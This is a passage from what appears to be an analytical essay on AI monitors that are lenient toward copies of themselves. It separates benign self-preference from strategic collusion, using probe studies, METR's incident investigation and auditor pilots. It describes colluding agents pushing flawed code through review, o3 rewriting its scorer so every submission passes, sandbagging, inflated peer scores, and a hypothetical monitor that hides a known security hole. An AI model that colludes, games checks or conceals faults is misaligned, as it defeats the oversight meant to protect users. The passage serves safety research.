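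In a second task, which is closer to the opening case, a board of agents reviewed a proposed code change with a hidden flaw, such as a missing access check, and the colluders tried to get the change approved. The probe caught 49% of these attempts at the same rate of false alarms.

A monitor like the second copy would have acquired its aim in training, without anyone telling it to collude. Mohsin and Rahman approximated this by fine-tuning some agents on colluders' replies, so that they pushed for the wrong option without being instructed to. The probe trained on instructed colluders ranked these agents above honestly fine-tuned ones almost perfectly (0.995), but at the threshold set earlier, it also falsely flagged 21% of the runs with honestly fine-tuned agents. The probe trained on free choices raised no false alarms in those runs, but it caught only 14% of the runs with a collusive goal.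 The fine-tuned agents may also have picked up some of the colluders' writing style, which a probe could detect without detecting a goal.

Mohsin and Rahman's probe performed at chance on another team's records of agents that had colluded without being told to. A simple classifier that counted words did much better, because those agents had discussed their plans openly.

### What METR could have tested

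METR's investigators had little time, and their job was to explain an incident, not to test GPT-5.6 Sol as an analyst. Still, some of these tests would have required only a change of prompt.

The investigators could have run the authorship test by giving the analysis agents the same transcript extracts and varying whether they identified the agent under review as GPT-5.6 Sol, HPIM or another company's model. They could also have compared reports on real transcripts, since their largest set contained 1,074 from HPIM and 122 from Sol. That comparison is harder to interpret because the two models did different things, so the investigators would have had to read a sample of each themselves to see whether the analysis agents were more lenient toward Sol than its conduct justified.

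Most of the transcripts came from HPIM, so the analysis agents were usually reading another model's work. If they were equally uncritical of both models, self-preference in the strict sense can't be the main explanation, though an OpenAI model might still find another OpenAI model's reasoning familiar. Commitment is also unlikely, because the agents presumably read the transcripts as material to analyse, not as their own earlier turns in the conversation.

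A simpler explanation is that the reviewed agents' justifications persuaded the analysis agents, who could read them in the private reasoning included in the transcripts. METR could have removed only the reasoning from some transcripts and asked for new reports. If these were harsher, the justifications would be a likely cause of the leniency, although removing the reasoning would also have removed some genuine evidence of what the reviewed agents intended.

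The consequences would also have been easy to vary. One prompt could have warned that OpenAI would delete the reviewed model after a damning report, and another that it would do so after a favourable one. Disguising the style was hardly practical, because the transcripts were often millions of tokens long and the exact wording of commands and messages was part of the evidence.

The investigators had checked too few acts by hand to compare trivial with serious faults. The errors they did find are slight evidence against collusion, because leaving data out of a figure and inventing differences between two datasets did not obviously help the reviewed agents. METR was also concerned that the reports might exaggerate how well the agents had coordinated, which would be unlikely in a cover-up.

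Reading the analysis agents' reasoning required OpenAI's permission. OpenAI was able to provide it, since METR (2026) had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning in June for an evaluation before the model's release. The most relevant reasoning would have been that behind the report on the malicious code change, where the analysis agent might have written that the description was deceptive and then decided to soften that judgment. A probe would have required access to the model's activations, and nobody has shown that probes can detect collusion that arises without instruction.

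The investigators got a second opinion, but from the same model. A model from another developer would have been less likely to share its habits or aims, but the two might have disagreed only because their standards differed, without either favouring anyone. In Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 rechecked 250 prompts that Claude models had graded for political even-handedness. The graders disagreed most about Meta's Llama 4. Anthropic looked into this and found that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of responses as even-handed when one of them sounded helpful but didn't engage with the request.

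On the published evidence, poor judgement and too much trust in the reviewed agents' justifications explain METR's experience better than collusion does. The investigators thought a reasonable human researcher would have avoided most of the errors, and that better prompts could have reduced some of the problems. Collusion is less likely but still possible, because nobody has run the tests on these transcripts that might have revealed a motive.

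### Auditing a model from the same company

METR's doubts led Hall and Thompson to run a pilot study of AI auditors in October 2026. They used METR transcripts in which people had already labelled the misbehaviour, so they could check the auditors' verdicts against human ones. The auditors were GPT-5, GPT-5 nano, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The auditors' high success rates at catching cheating and hidden ability come partly from easy cases. In one, which every auditor caught, OpenAI's o3 model altered the function that measured its performance and wrote in its reasoning that the official scorer would now treat every submission as correct. The cases of hidden ability were mostly artificial. Typically, someone had instructed a model to do badly and then edited the instruction out of its reasoning. An auditor's record on such cases may not predict how well it catches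 a model that hides its ability without being told to.

Hall and Thompson also tried Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both models refused to label the transcripts. The researchers kept METR's prompt to make their results comparable with METR's, and they think a different prompt might have got the models to label them. An automated system that treated a missing answer as a pass would wrongly record these refusals as lenient verdicts, and the models would then seem to be protecting the agents they had declined to assess.

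The pilot leaves open whether a model can fairly audit another model from its own company, which Hall and Thompson say they are beginning to study. Human labels should make this easier to measure if the transcripts cover several companies' models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an OpenAI auditor misses 20% of the misbehaviour by OpenAI's agents and 12% of that by Google's, while an Anthropic auditor misses 18% and 12% of the same cases. Then 6 points of the OpenAI auditor's 8-point gap probably arise because the misbehaviour by OpenAI's agents is harder to spot. Only the other 2 points would suggest that the OpenAI auditor favours its own company's models, and we could not tell from them whether it does so on purpose.

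## Why the two are confused

People confuse self-preference with strategic collusion partly because researchers use the word "collusion" for both.

### Broad and narrow definitions

Mahbub and Feng, who ran the experiment with synonyms, have defined collusion as an agent's failure to keep to its assigned role because of its interaction with other agents, and they count harmful self-preference as an example. The judge's role was to pick the right answer, so when it picked its own wrong answer, it colluded in this broad sense, even if it sincerely judged that answer to be right. In their paper on the experiment, they call the same behaviour harmful self-preference, so a reader can find the same results described by either term.

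Strategic collusion is much narrower than the broad definition, which requires neither knowledge of the fault nor a shared aim. The broad definition covers the evaluators that raised a failing peer's score, because they abandoned their role because of another agent, even though they seem to have acted alone. It would also cover METR's analysis agents if the reviewed agents' justifications persuaded them. Taken literally, it even covers a monitor that another agent has deceived, though few people would say that a guard fooled by a thief's forged pass had colluded with the thief.

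The broad definition may also fit harmful self-preference less well than it seems. A judge that has misunderstood a story will pick the wrong answer whoever wrote it, so its failure doesn't really result from interacting with a copy of itself. When Roytburg and colleagues reran this kind of test, they found that little of the failure was specific to the judge's own answers.

### Words that suggest a motive

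Roytburg and colleagues criticise researchers' habit of describing judges' biases as if they were human character traits. "Narcissism" is a common example, and their own title asks whether language models that judge are "really narcissists". The word suggests a judge that recognises its own answer and rates it highly for that reason. The experiments measured only the judges' choices, which could also come from a preference for familiar wording.

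Mahbub and Feng use a similar word, in quotation marks, when they call DeepSeek-V3 more "egotistical" than other judges. According to the answer key, DeepSeek-V3 gave the better answer in 66% of its comparisons with other models, but it judged its own answer better in 73%. The weaker models underrated their own answers, and nobody describes that as humility. "Overconfident" would describe DeepSeek-V3's gap without implying that the model cares about itself.

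Yang and colleagues go furthest, calling six of their judges "Machiavellian" because they can assess quality accurately while "strategically exhibiting self-preference". A judge gets the label if it gets at least 80 of 100 pairs right in the competence check and favours itself by more than 8 percentage points. Neither test measures strategy. In the pairs of equal quality, a judge that picked its own answer was not covering up a worse one.

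The cut-offs also produce odd results. Gemma 3 12B favoured itself by 18.1 points but found the better answer in only 78 of the 100 test pairs, so Yang and colleagues class it as an "Incompetent Randomizer". Gemma 3 27B favoured itself by slightly less, 15.2 points, but got 81 pairs right, so they class it as Machiavellian. Two more correct picks would have put the smaller model in the Machiavellian class too.

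Judges that passed the same test but favoured other models by more than 8 points are "Blindly Biased". Claude Sonnet 4.5 is in this group, although no experiment showed that its bias was more blind than LongCat's bias towards itself. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate a model's preference for itself from a preference for models with similar training. They therefore have little basis for calling either preference strategic.

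The title of the self-attribution study by Khullar and colleagues describes AI monitors that "go easy on themselves". The phrase is mild, but going easy on someone usually means knowing that they deserve worse. The researchers think the effect is unlikely to have the same causes as collusion by scheming monitors, but someone who has seen only the title wouldn't guess that.

### The same symptom and the same route

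Loose language causes so much trouble because benign self-preference and strategic collusion look the same in a monitor's log. In both cases, a developer sees that the monitor approved faulty work by a copy of itself.

Khullar and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a document leak as very risky in a new conversation but as harmless when the leak appeared as its own action. Someone who saw only those two ratings could reasonably suspect a cover-up, because the model can evidently detect the danger but then reports none. The rest of the data makes a cover-up less likely, because a few ratings shifted just as sharply the other way. In those cases, the model rated its own action as risky after rating it as harmless in the new conversation, which a model trying to protect itself would have no reason to do.

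Self-recognition adds to the confusion because it could lead to either kind of failure. A teacher who recognises her daughter's handwriting on an unsigned exam may mark it generously without realising it, or she may do it on purpose. Proving that she recognised the handwriting doesn't show whether the generous marking was deliberate.

Roytburg and colleagues note that researchers have interpreted self-preference as evidence of situational awareness, which is roughly a model's knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in. Carlsmith treats this kind of awareness as one of the conditions for scheming. Together, these two ideas make a judge that prefers its own answers look partway to scheming. But self-preference is weak evidence of situational awareness, since most of the preference that earlier studies measured was ordinary misjudgement. A model can also know a great deal about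 its situation without having a motive to scheme.

### The case for a single category

Still, people have good reasons to put all these failures in one category. Suppose the developer in the opening case has to decide whether a second copy of the coding model can be the only check on software that stores hospital records. If she plans for the worst case, she assumes that the monitor will pass anything it can. The missing size check exposes the same records whether the monitor overlooked it out of habit or hid it deliberately, so she needs another safeguard that doesn't depend on this monitor, whatever its motives.

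A broad category is also much easier to measure. A researcher with an answer key or a set of known faults can count how often a monitor fails when it reviews a copy's work. Nobody has a comparably reliable test for motives, and a scheming monitor might try to defeat one. If researchers recorded a failure only after proving strategic collusion, they would leave out some of the most worrying behaviour seen so far, including that of evaluators that knowingly inflated a peer's score, because nothing showed that the peer was cooperating. A safety check that looked only for scheming would also have passed the lenient monitors that Khullar and colleagues tested.

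There may not even be a sharp line between the two. If training did turn a careless reviewer into a colluding one, it would be hard to say when collusion began. A broad category covers the whole process, so the developer could raise the alarm while the reviewer was still only careless.

### What the cause still decides

The argument works for the developer's first decision, whether to rely on the monitor alone. It works less well for later decisions, because planning for the worst case requires knowing what it is. A realistic test can estimate the share of misses that is the worst case for a biased monitor, but it will probably not include the single action that is the worst case for a colluding one. A good average record should therefore reassure the developer much more about bias than about collusion. The cause also affects which repairs last, since a fresh conversation removes the commitment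 effect but leaves a trained motive in place.

Using "collusion" for both behaviors can also make a remedy sound better than it is. Mahbub and Feng reduced collusion in the broad sense by replacing two words in the judges' answers. A developer who took the word in its narrow sense might conclude that swapping a few synonyms makes a monitor less likely to hide a security hole for its copy, which the experiment didn't test.

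To be safe, she could treat every lenient verdict as strategic, but this has a drawback too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that her biased monitor misses 20 of 100 unsafe patches, and she replaces it with a weaker model from another company that misses 30. If the first monitor was never colluding, the replacement lets ten more unsafe patches through without preventing any collusion.

The broad term is most useful for recording failures and estimating how much unsafe work could get past a monitor. It is misleading when someone uses it to explain a failure, choose a repair or predict what the monitor will do next. Developers can use both definitions if they record each failure separately from its cause, and list the cause as "unknown" until someone has investigated.

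### The comparison with human auditors

Accountants faced a similar question after the scandals at Enron and other American companies. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) argued that the real problem was unconscious bias, not fraud, and that even honest auditors could unintentionally distort a company's figures. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) adds that bias and fraud respond to different incentives. It criticises US regulators for looking for an email or memo proving deliberate corruption in hearings in 2000, since an auditor who is unaware of his bias has no corrupt intent to write down. A biased AI monitor may likewise leave no incriminating reasoning and still be unreliable, but its bias has a different source. An auditor's client pays the fees, can dismiss the firm and may later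 offer the auditor a job. A monitor has no fees or career at stake, and it can favour familiar text without gaining anything. The remedies for auditors therefore don't carry over well. In Martin's summary of the 2002 article, they include rotating audit firms between clients and banning clients from dismissing an auditor during a fixed contract, but rotating instances with the same weights would leave any trained bias in place. Moore and colleagues also suggest that bias can grow into fraud over several years, as an auditor excuses one doubtful practice, then a worse one to justify the first, and finally joins the client in a cover-up. An instance that remembers nothing between reviews can't progress from bias to fraud in this way, although a monitor that kept notes or went on training perhaps could.

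### Two opposite mistakes

One mistake is to read ordinary bias as collusion. Roytburg and colleagues warn that remedies aimed at the wrong cases "risk catching the wrong culprit", and their results on short programming exercises show how easily this could happen. Qwen2.5 3B gave its own wrong programs a 50.1% chance of being picked over correct ones, the highest of eleven judges, but it was just as likely to pick other models' wrong programs. Qwen2.5 72B gave its own wrong programs only a 25.8% chance, one of the lowest, yet this was 10.3 points more than it gave other models' wrong programs, the largest gap of any judge. Someone who compared only the 50.1% and 25.8% figures would have wrongly concluded that the smaller model favoured its own work and the larger one did not. The larger model's gap is evidence that it favours its own work, but not that it does so in pursuit of an aim.

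A false accusation can also lead to a harmful repair. If DeepSeek-V3 really stuck to its own answers out of egotism, then disguising those answers would be an obvious remedy. Mahbub and Feng found that replacing two words did make it fairer when its own answer was wrong. But when they included the cases in which its answer was right, its overall accuracy fell by 2.8%, presumably because it also abandoned some good answers. (Six of the nine judges became more accurate overall, so the remedy isn't a bad one in general.)

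The opposite mistake is to dismiss a cover-up as ordinary bias, which becomes easier as the evidence for ordinary bias grows. A developer who knows that her monitor favours its copies can explain every lenient verdict innocently, and she will usually be right. Suppose the monitor passes 20 of 100 unsafe patches, including the one with the missing size check. She attributes all 20 to self-preference, moves the reviews into fresh conversations and closes the matter without reading the monitor's reasoning on that patch. In that reasoning, the monitor had identified the missing check and given a reason for not reporting it.

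Engineers who often hear "collusion" used loosely for judges that favor their own phrasing may not react when someone reports a monitor that concealed a fault. A lenient verdict can be a good reason to look further even if it doesn't prove scheming. In the peer-preservation study, Gemini 3 Pro's inflated scores could have passed for generous marking if nobody had read its reasoning.
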